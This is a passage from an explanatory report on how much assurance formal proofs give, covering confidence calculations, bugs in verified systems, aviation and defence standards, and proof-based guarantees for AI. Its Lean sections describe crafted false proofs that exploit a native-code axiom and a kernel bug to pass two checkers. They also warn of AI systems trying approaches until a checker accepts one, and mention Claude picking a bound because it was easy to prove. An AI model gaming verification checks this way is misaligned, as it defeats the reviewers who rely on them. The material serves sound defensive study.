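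Littlewood and Wright represented these links in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. They then calculated how much doubt remains if the system passes 4,602 tests without a failure and verification also succeeds. In one example, the tests alone leave 12% doubt, the proof alone leaves 12%, and both together leave 4.5%, which is more than the 1.4% you would get by multiplying the two doubts. In another example, the tests alone leave 7.4%, and adding the proof lowers this only to 6.2%.

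Adding a successful proof can slightly reduce confidence if errors in the specification and the test oracle are very likely to occur together. In the model, any system passes verification against a wrong specification, whereas a faulty system will probably fail against a correct one. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is wrong. If a wrong specification usually comes with a faulty oracle, the proof also makes the tests less convincing.

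Littlewood and Wright found a much larger effect in an example with tests alone. An imaginary expert starts with 99.6% confidence in the claim. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

This happens because the expert was almost sure beforehand that the system failed on about 4 demands in 10,000. That rate would satisfy the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in the tests. Since the tests showed none, the expert now suspects that the oracle missed failures, and the probability that it is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also thinks that a faulty oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

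Littlewood and Wright found these beliefs by computer search, and they take no position on whether real experts ever hold similar ones. But developers can reduce the problem fairly easily by having one group write the specification and another decide the correct test results. For the insulin system, doctors could work out safe doses for a sample of patients without seeing the formula that the developers proved.

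### The dispute over confidence numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. A method's inventors had usually presented one example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples where the method gave an implausible answer, often by slightly changing the inventors' own, and found them for most of the methods.

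Denney, Pai and Habli calculate confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a completely wrong specification would score half the maximum, even though it gives no reason to think the computation is correct. In another method, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

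Averages also depend on how the author divides up the argument. With one sub-claim at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger sub-claim into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Authors could make a partial formalization look better than it is by listing each lemma of a proof as a separate sub-claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these problems come mostly from using numbers to judge whether an argument is sound. In their approach, reviewers first look for defeaters and check that the sub-claims entail the conclusion. They calculate confidence only for arguments that pass, and an argument with a hopeless specification or hazard list would fail. They also multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the conditions that the argument step depends on, so 90% confidence in the sub-claims and 85% in the hazard list gives 76.5%.

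Their answer about splitting is weaker. They say that if an author divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. This is true of tests but not of proofs, since each lemma is at least as certain as the theorem that depends on it. Their formula avoids the problem if the author weights each sub-claim by its share of the risk, because the ten lemmas would then share the original sub-claim's weight.

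Bloomfield and Rushby's main proposal is to choose the formula according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. They show how much this matters with three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may be linked in any way | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
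| Each covers an equal share of the dangers | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The insulin argument belongs in the top row, where the original doubts of 5%, 5% and 20% give 70% confidence. An author who presented the cap, the sensor and the specialists' judgment as three independent reasons to think the system is safe could use the bottom row and report 99.95%. Reviewers should therefore check that the formula fits the argument before they debate the numbers in it.

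*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to make such choices. The method is compositional, meaning that it calculates confidence in the whole argument from its parts and the way they are joined. It replaces a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An untested claim gets (0, 0, 1), while a claim with strong evidence on both sides might get (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though a single probability could be 50% for both.

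Every link in the diagram also has numbers for how well the evidence or sub-claim supports the claim above it. In Herd and colleagues' worked example, each link has 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty if the claim below it is true. Even when they give every piece of evidence full belief, as one might for a flawless proof, the main claim reaches only 0.86 belief, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty that comes entirely from the links.

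Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their operations for combining separate claims or sources assume the evidence is independent, and that this assumption is often false, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. People must also make a great many judgments about the links in a large argument. Herd and colleagues give an example of how their method works, but they do not test whether its results are trustworthy, so they do not provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway wanted. Bloomfield and Rushby's report also relies on worked examples, so it does not provide that evidence either.

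Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. As a contrasting example, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

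### What rough numbers are good for

If the numbers are guesses, nobody should release a system because a calculation gave 96% and the threshold was 95%. Guesses can still help developers decide what to work on. In the insulin example, the specialists' judgment deserves attention before the cap whether the doubt about it is 10% or 30%, unless that doubt is much harder to reduce than the doubt about the cap. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such comparisons. They no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, but they would keep it as a warning sign that an argument needs a closer look.

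The proof about the cap lowers the bound only if the reviewer's remaining doubt about the proof and its specification is below the original 5%. If the reviewer has 5% doubt about the specification alone, the proof can't lower the bound, so the developers should have doctors review the specification before anyone spends months on the proof.

When a risk is very small, there is more room for error in the guesses. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report's estimate of a risk is one in a billion, and they revise it to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their whole approach is mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

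Developers can also use the same formula to work backwards from a risk that people would accept. Suppose people would accept a 1 in a million chance of disaster, and the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The developers then need a reason to think that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000 even if the argument is flawed. A more detailed proof from the same assumptions would not provide that reason, but an independent backup might.

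## What has gone wrong in systems that were proved correct?

Littlewood and Rushby's bound depends on the probability that a proved component is still imperfect, which assessors mostly have to guess. Researchers have searched real systems for faults that remained after a proof of correctness. Their results give some idea of where such systems fail, but don't yield a failure rate.

### Three distributed systems

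Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if one crashes or the network misbehaves. All three systems came with machine-checked proofs that they followed their protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fuzzed it, and checked whether bugs known from other systems also occurred in these. They found 16 bugs:

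| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If a user interrupted IronFleet's verifier, it reported that the files had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client program tested a condition that was always true |
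| Protocols | 0 | |

One of the shim bugs broke the very property that Chapar's developers had proved. Chapar stores values under names and promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke the promise with three clients connected to different servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
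2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first update a second time. The receiving server checks that every update this one depends on has already arrived. That is true, so the server applies the old update again, and "Request" turns back into "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply", then looks up "key" and gets "NA". C sees a reply to a request that, as far as C can tell, nobody made.

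Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency is guaranteed as long as the network matches their formal model. The theorem is correct under that assumption, but UDP doesn't satisfy it, so client C still gets the wrong answer.

A bug in IronFleet's tools was potentially worse, because it could have hidden any number of other bugs. The developers had packaged a 64-bit theorem prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. A separate build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at a summary line that showed zero errors, and so missed the next line, which reported the crash. As a result, it passed and built every program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The build took about as long as usual, so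 a developer could easily have missed the problem.

The other specification bug is more debatable. If a client gets no answer, it sends its request again, and the server should not carry out the request twice. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, and that their definition of linearizability, the property they had proved, did not rule out carrying out a request twice. They added a comment to the code saying so. Either way, someone building a payment system on IronFleet could have wrongly assumed that the proof ruled out charging a customer twice.

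The zero in the table means that Fonseca and colleagues never caught a server breaking the protocol's rules, but verified code did crash. In Verdi, when one server tried to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory and crashed in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The researchers count this as a shim bug because the function did what its specification required and the proof did not cover memory use.

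After the search, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit called PK, which tests what surrounds the verified code. It replaces the verified code with simple test programs and runs them on the real shim layer, while a fuzzer duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns false error messages from the operating system. It also gives the verifier cases that should fail. To test a specification, it disables random pieces of the program and checks whether the rest still passes. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the check that was always true and the interrupted verifier. Its designers already knew about these bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share in a new system.

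For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four distributed systems without proofs, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users. Still, protocols are hard to get right, and they found no protocol bugs in three verified systems after months of searching, which is good evidence that the proofs helped.

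But the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 in the sample, so a perfect proof of the protocols would have left nearly all of the reported bugs in place. About 70% of the bugs were in management tools and in data storage on single machines. These counts do not measure how much damage each bug does, and a protocol bug can corrupt data on every computer at once.

### CompCert

Tests of a verified compiler had already found a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without warning.

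One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had used Coq to prove that the compiled program behaves as the C program does. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the C code for the verified part. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal specification of PowerPC processors, which omitted the fact that a certain instruction has only 16 bits for a number. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing numbers that did not fit. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected them.

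Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stage, which optimizes the code, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. They found none there after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end, partly in response to their bug reports. By early 2011, their test-program generator, Csmith, could no longer make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code.

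Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, later ran two million more random programs through newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong code. Two ordinary compilers, GCC and Clang, made only one mistake between them with their optimizers off, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. But CompCert generates better code than they do in that mode, and Regehr expected them to make a few mistakes per million programs with their optimizers on. CompCert's creator, Xavier Leroy, replied that Csmith had been a great help in finding C programs on which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows this because it applies only when compilation succeeds, so even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, like the insulin software that always sends out zero.

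*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes later bugs, most of them at the other end of the compiler, where unverified code expands the finished instructions and writes them out as text. In one case, this code wrote the inputs of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. In another, a faulty check in a routine for copying memory led to wrong code on four families of processors.

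They also found specifications that were wrong about which registers (the processor's small storage slots) certain instructions overwrite. These mistakes seem to have done no harm, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But if a developer had added a common optimization that used them, CompCert would have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed. Before then, neither testing the compiler's output nor rechecking the proofs would have exposed the mistakes.

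### A compression library written and proved by AI

In February 2026, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reported that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression level,

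decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Claude chose the one-gigabyte limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not because of anything in the file format. The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two functions that just copied their input would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, so it does not apply to a malformed file that an attacker writes by hand.

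Two months later, the blogger kirancodes used a Claude agent to attack lean-zip with such files, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent got a copy without the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified made it stop early. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults outside it.

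One bug was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and was not covered by any proof. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The program can then read in far more data than the 23 bytes can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers often use errors like this to take over programs. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault.

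The clean result in the verified code is probably better evidence for writing software in a language like Lean than for this particular proof. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the original data back. Lean's type system rules out many memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not anyone proves the program correct. The archive parser had no theorems, and the fuzzers found no memory error in its own code either. Claude, which reviewed the code without knowing that anyone had verified it, also credited the type system.

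### False proofs that Lean accepted

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which the security company published in September 2026, describes a fault that affected proofs directly. Anthropic had recently announced a real formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a fake one that fits in a screenshot:

1. Take a piece of text and ask Lean for a one-byte slice of it, starting at a position far beyond the end.
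2. By the definition in Lean's logic, the slice is empty.
3. The compiled version of the same function returns the whole text instead.
4. Prove from the definition that the slice is empty, and prove by running the compiled code that it is not. From this contradiction Lean can derive any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's editor put its usual blue check marks beside the theorem even though one of the available axioms was false. According to Lean's manual, the marks mean that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the files it imports.

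Lean had added that axiom automatically. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, normally works through calculations by the rules of the logic. This can be slow, so a user may choose to run compiled code instead. The kernel can't confirm the answer, so Lean records it as an axiom. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones, but the list for the fake proof contained a fourth with "native" in its name, so the proof depended on the compiled code giving the right answer. The extra axiom shows a reviewer that the trusted base now includes the compiler, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because legitimate proofs use this shortcut too.

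Lean's developers fixed the memory problem behind the bug within about three hours and the mismatch between logic and compiled code within five days.

Checking the list of axioms doesn't help when the kernel itself is faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles certain data types. The proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by someone else in another programming language. The copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to get past both checkers. A few days earlier, *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) had announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of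 GPT-5.6 Sol.

These bugs complicate a reassuring 2017 finding by Fonseca and colleagues that the serious bugs in verification tools were all outside the core that does the reasoning. Their study had not set out to look for bugs in the core. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but they were not very worried, because nobody working on CompCert would exploit such a bug on purpose and doing so by accident seemed highly unlikely. There is more reason to worry about an AI system that tries thousands of approaches until the checker accepts one. Lean's manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs like proofs from someone who may be trying to cheat.

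Researchers disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He thinks it safer to keep the kernel small and build complicated features, such as the data types involved in the Collatz bug, outside it. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's point, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anybody was relying on.

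Lean's developers have continued to add checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Lean came with four besides its own. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that, if standard set theory is consistent, this checker cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura expects any remaining faults to be mostly in Lean's compiler or runtime, which is where the lean-zip fuzzers found the memory error.

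### Why the faults were at the edges

This pattern follows partly from what a proof is, because any fault that remains after a valid proof must be in the trusted base or in a property that nobody specified. Fonseca and colleagues add that a verified component can break its specified behaviour only if somebody makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas one mistake is enough in unverified code.

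No one could have known from logic alone that the proofs of these systems would hold up under months of attack, or that so many faults would lie in so little code. Fonseca and colleagues blame the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which usually come to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. A reviewer with limited time should probably start there. However, Fonseca and colleagues did not search the operating system or the hardware, so they could not have found a fault like row-hammer.

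The evidence is also thin. It comes from five systems, and the three that Fonseca and colleagues studied were research prototypes. The fuzzing of lean-zip lasted less than a day. Each search was also better at finding some faults than others. Csmith, for example, was designed to find mistakes in optimization.

The properties involved were also much simpler than the safety of an AI system. De Moura concedes that even among ordinary programs, zlib is simpler than a database. In each of these systems, someone could state precisely what the program should do, and a machine could often detect a failure, such as a crash or a disagreement between two compilers. No program can determine from a dose of insulin whether it was safe for the patient. The proof for the insulin system also covers only a single line of code, leaving out the neural network, the sensor, the pump and the patient.

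## What do safety standards require before a proof counts as evidence?

Regulators in some industries have had to decide which of these faults a developer must rule out before a proof counts as evidence. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules. DO-178, the main route to approval for aircraft software, sets objectives and leaves the methods to the developer. Developers turn the aircraft system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then detailed low-level ones, then source code, and then an executable program. At each step they must show that the result matches what they started from.

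DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation software standard, set 66 objectives for the most critical software. It mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and developers had to persuade the authorities to accept them case by case. Airbus did so for the A380. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, set general terms for their use.

### What a proof may replace in an aircraft

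Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe with their co-authors how Airbus replaced some unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, with "unit proofs":

1. During design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for a function in logic, as conditions on its inputs and outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in C.
3. A tool tries to prove that the code meets the conditions, and an engineer analyses the results.

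Airbus used unit proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tested the assembled software against them, including the software's timing and behaviour on the hardware.

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the draft rules in 2010. Formal analysis could replace tests of some properties of the executable program, such as its stack memory use, which Verdi's proof had left out. But testing would "always remain mandatory" and would stay the main way to verify that program. In 2020, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* confirmed that developers who use formal methods on the executable program must still meet all the usual objectives for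 it, plus one more.

### Conditions on the proof

Several of the conditions that Brown and colleagues describe correspond to faults that researchers have found in proved systems:

| What developers must show | A fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| The method never reports that a property is true when it may be false | IronFleet's build tool passed every program after its prover crashed |
| Every assumption is stated and justified | Chapar's proof assumed a network that never delivers an update twice |
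| The formal requirement is faithful to the informal one | A theorem is weaker than the requirement it stands for |
| What holds for the source code also holds for the compiled program | A compiler produces wrong code |

Formal models usually leave things out, so the draft required a "conservative representation", meaning that anything true of the model must also be true of the real thing. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, illustrates this with a controller that turns a power supply on and off in response to three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two simplified models that leave out *y*. In the first model, the power stays off after *z* until the next *x*. This is false of the real controller, because *y* can also turn the power on, so an electrician who relied on a proof from this model could touch a live wire. The second model implies that the power stays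 on after *x* until the next *z*, but not that it stays off after *z* until the next *x*, so developers can rely on what they prove from it.

Joyce, who took part in the drafting, was unsure what evidence would convince an authority that a method was sound or that a model was conservative. Reviewers can only compare a model with what they know. Before anyone discovered the row-hammer fault, reviewers would probably have accepted a model in which memory changes only when a program writes to it.

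The draft also required developers to assess the proof tools and qualify them where necessary. Few formal methods tools had been qualified, so NASA commissioned simulated qualifications of two between 2014 and 2016.

### Finding what nobody specified

Developers who rely on tests must measure whether the tests exercised every part of the code. A gap can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. This measurement makes little sense for a proof, so DO-333 has four other checks, which Moy and Ledinot summarize:

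- The developers have verified every requirement and justified the assumptions.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
- All of the code traces back to a requirement. People must check this by review or by some other analysis that is not formal.

The insulin software would fail the check on outputs because "the dose is at most *C*" does not specify which dose to send. The developers would have to write something like "the output is min(*d*, *C*)", which would rule out software that always sends zero. But the new requirement still allows the neural network to produce a *d* that is far too low. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement.

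Developers get limited credit for partial formalization under these rules. According to Joyce, the drafting group found it practical to establish coverage of a software component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture. If developers use some tests to show that a component's executable code meets its requirements, they must measure how much of the code the tests exercised, just as they would without any proofs. Joyce worried that developers might do almost as much testing as before.

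### Do the aviation rules work?

Moy and Ledinot report that, since DO-178B came out in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Developers achieved this impressive record mostly with reviews and tests, so it is not evidence for proofs. It also excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implements a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as designed. Moy and Ledinot also write that errors in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements, not the code.

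The article's evidence for proofs is mainly about effort. Airbus found that unit proofs took less effort overall than unit tests, largely because engineers could rerun the proofs after a change. The aircraft maker Dassault used formal tools to check that its flight-control software could cope with abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis took about a month of one person's work and then saved about a month on each release. These are the companies' own figures, and one of the article's authors worked for a firm that sells verification tools. The article does not compare how many faults proofs and tests found.

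Developers cannot test the most critical aircraft software for long enough before release to measure its failure rate. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that such software corresponds to a failure rate of one in a billion per flying hour, while tests before release can usually demonstrate only about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per hour. They cite an estimate that demonstrating the lower rate would take 114,155 years of testing. Standards therefore ask developers to follow a rigorous process. Habli and colleagues quote the safety researcher John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes lead to lower failure rates, although he did not consider this conclusive.

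Habli and colleagues want developers to add an explicit argument linking the evidence to each of the product's safety functions. A proof is at least about the product itself, unlike a record that staff followed the right steps. DO-333's conditions help an assessor decide whether to believe the theorem, but somebody still has to argue that what it proves makes the aircraft safer. NASA later wrote out DO-178C's implicit argument as an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases.

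### Common Criteria

Security has its own standard, the Common Criteria, under which independent laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and operating systems at one of seven assurance levels. Only the top two levels require formal proof. At level 6, developers must write a formal model of the product's security policy (the rules about who may do what) and prove that the model cannot reach an insecure state. At level 7, they must also write a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and prove that the two correspond.

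These rules guard against a design that contradicts its own security policy. They do not require a proof about the source code, so seL4's proof went further in that respect. Evaluators at both levels also test the product and try to break into it.

There is little evidence about how much the formal requirements add, and certified products sometimes fail. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips made by Infineon. The attacker measures a chip's electromagnetic radiation during a calculation whose duration depends on a secret, and uses the measurements to work out the secret key. The weakness went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. A formal model of the security policy would not normally include radiation or the duration of a calculation, so a proof about that model could not have exposed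 the weakness.

### The standard that made proof compulsory

DO-333 allows proofs and the Common Criteria require them only for the highest certificates, but the UK Ministry of Defence once tried to require them for all its safety-critical software. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would determine how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft of Defence Standard 00-55 followed in May. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) recounts that the draft required developers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally, and that several defence companies tried to get it withdrawn. The ministry issued it anyway, as an interim standard in 1991 and in full in 1997.

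The Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991) was meant to stop developers from relying on tests alone where a software fault could kill. It covered the development of the software and the tools used for it, but not the safety of the whole system.

The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. It had expected another standard, 00-56, to provide guidance on software. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, writes that this guidance "proved elusive" and that the obsolete standard remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry brought 00-55 back in December 2014, but the new issue recommended civil standards such as DO-178.

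This history shows that a requirement for proof can be hard to keep if the industry resists it. It does not show that compulsory proof failed to make software safer, because nobody seems to have compared software developed with and without it. Jones and Thomas describe similar industry resistance elsewhere. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for the most critical software, and large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory. When the UK's air traffic control company was considering formal proofs for a new system, somebody at a meeting objected that the regulator might then always demand such strong evidence.

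Jones and Thomas think formal methods are most useful early in a project, before there is code to prove correct. For an earlier air traffic system, the software company Praxis wrote a formal specification while it was still bidding for the contract, which led to more than 100 requests for clarification. Thomas founded Praxis, so this account is not neutral. But two outside researchers who studied the project also concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code.

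### What AI developers have to show

AI developers face no comparable rules about proofs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives examples of suitable ways to evaluate a model, including benchmarks, attacks by testers, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but not formal proof. The code comes closest to discussing proof in a list of possible safety measures, which includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. It does not explain what would make such a guarantee acceptable.

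The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also relied mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and set no conditions for a proof. Lee and colleagues observe that regulators and developers increasingly use thresholds instead, such as an amount of computing power or a safety test score.

Proofs are also fairly uncommon in research on AI safety cases. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues sorted the evidence in the studies they reviewed into seven overlapping kinds. They list about 42 studies that explicitly use tests and other observations of behaviour, about 20 that use risk models, about 18 that use expert judgment and about 14 that use formal methods. Most of the 14 also use tests. Some of the studies are not about AI, so these figures may overstate how common proofs are in safety cases for today's AI models.

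When a safety case includes a proof, Lee and colleagues recommend that reviewers check whether the proof is sound, the tools are qualified, the verified model corresponds to the real system, and the assumptions are traceable. These checks are close to those in DO-333, but no developer has to follow the recommendation.

### What would carry over from aviation

Those conditions would suit the ordinary code around an AI model. Engineers can agree in advance that an AI system may run only approved tools, or that no insulin dose may exceed the cap, and then prove that the code enforces the rule. The proof about the cap would still hold after any change to the neural network, because it covers every *d*.

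These standards would be much harder to apply to the model itself. In aviation, other engineers settle the system's safety requirements before DO-178 applies, so the people writing a proof know what the software is supposed to do. With large AI models, as Lee and colleagues stress, developers discover many of the capabilities and risks only after training. A developer could still write a requirement then, but might choose one mainly because it is easy to prove, as Claude did with the one-gigabyte limit in lean-zip.

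The rule against leftover code would be even harder to satisfy. An aircraft developer must be able to trace all code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Aircraft software also stays fixed after certification, but an AI supplier may change its model without telling the businesses that use it. A proof about the old model would not automatically apply to the new one.

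In aviation, a proof's assumptions are typically limits on the software's surroundings, such as the range of values a sensor can produce, and engineers can check them against the sensor. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the assumptions would have to include what those people do with its advice.

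## Can a proof about a model of the world give assurance about the world?

The people and things that an AI system affects can enter a proof if somebody writes a mathematical model of them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making the case for powerful AI systems this way. They argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds, and because the conditions of use will change after release. Their proposal has three parts:

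- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to accept.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the model.

Without a world model, developers can prove things only about what the software puts out. The theorem about the insulin cap, for example, concerns a number and not a patient. Suppose the developers want to prove that no dose takes a patient's blood glucose below 4 millimoles per litre, roughly the level at which it becomes too low. A very crude model might be that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 4, and that nothing else lowers it. If the patient starts at *g* and receives *d* units, the lowest possible result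 in this model is *g* − 4*d*. A dose is therefore safe in the model if

*d* ≤ (*g* − 4)/4

At a glucose level of 12, the limit is 2 units. The neural network may suggest any dose, and a few lines of code block any that break the rule. As with the cap, this works without anyone having to understand the network. Supporters of the proposal call such a checker a gatekeeper.

### What the guarantee depends on

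The strongest guarantee in the proposal is a proof that the system never violates its specification in the model. Where that is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proved upper limit on the probability:

P(violation | world model) ≤ *δ*

They would also accept an estimate of such a limit if the estimate is certain to approach the right value with more computation. The world model can be a single description or a set of candidates weighted by how well they fit the data.

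Everything here is conditional on the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens if it may be wrong. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most *ε* of failing, given that it has held so far. If the developers have proved that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

An insulin pump that decides on a dose every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If *ε* is one in a million, the formula gives at least a 90% chance of a year without a violation. If *ε* is one in 100,000, the lower bound is only 35%. The true chance may be higher, since a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm. The value of *ε* has to be estimated by observing patients, and a better proof would not change it.

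Over a single day, the same *ε* of one in 100,000 gives 99.7%. This is one reason supporters suggest guarantees that expire after a short time. But renewing the guarantee every morning doesn't improve the yearly figure unless someone also checks whether the model still fits.

### Dickson: no complete rules to prove things from

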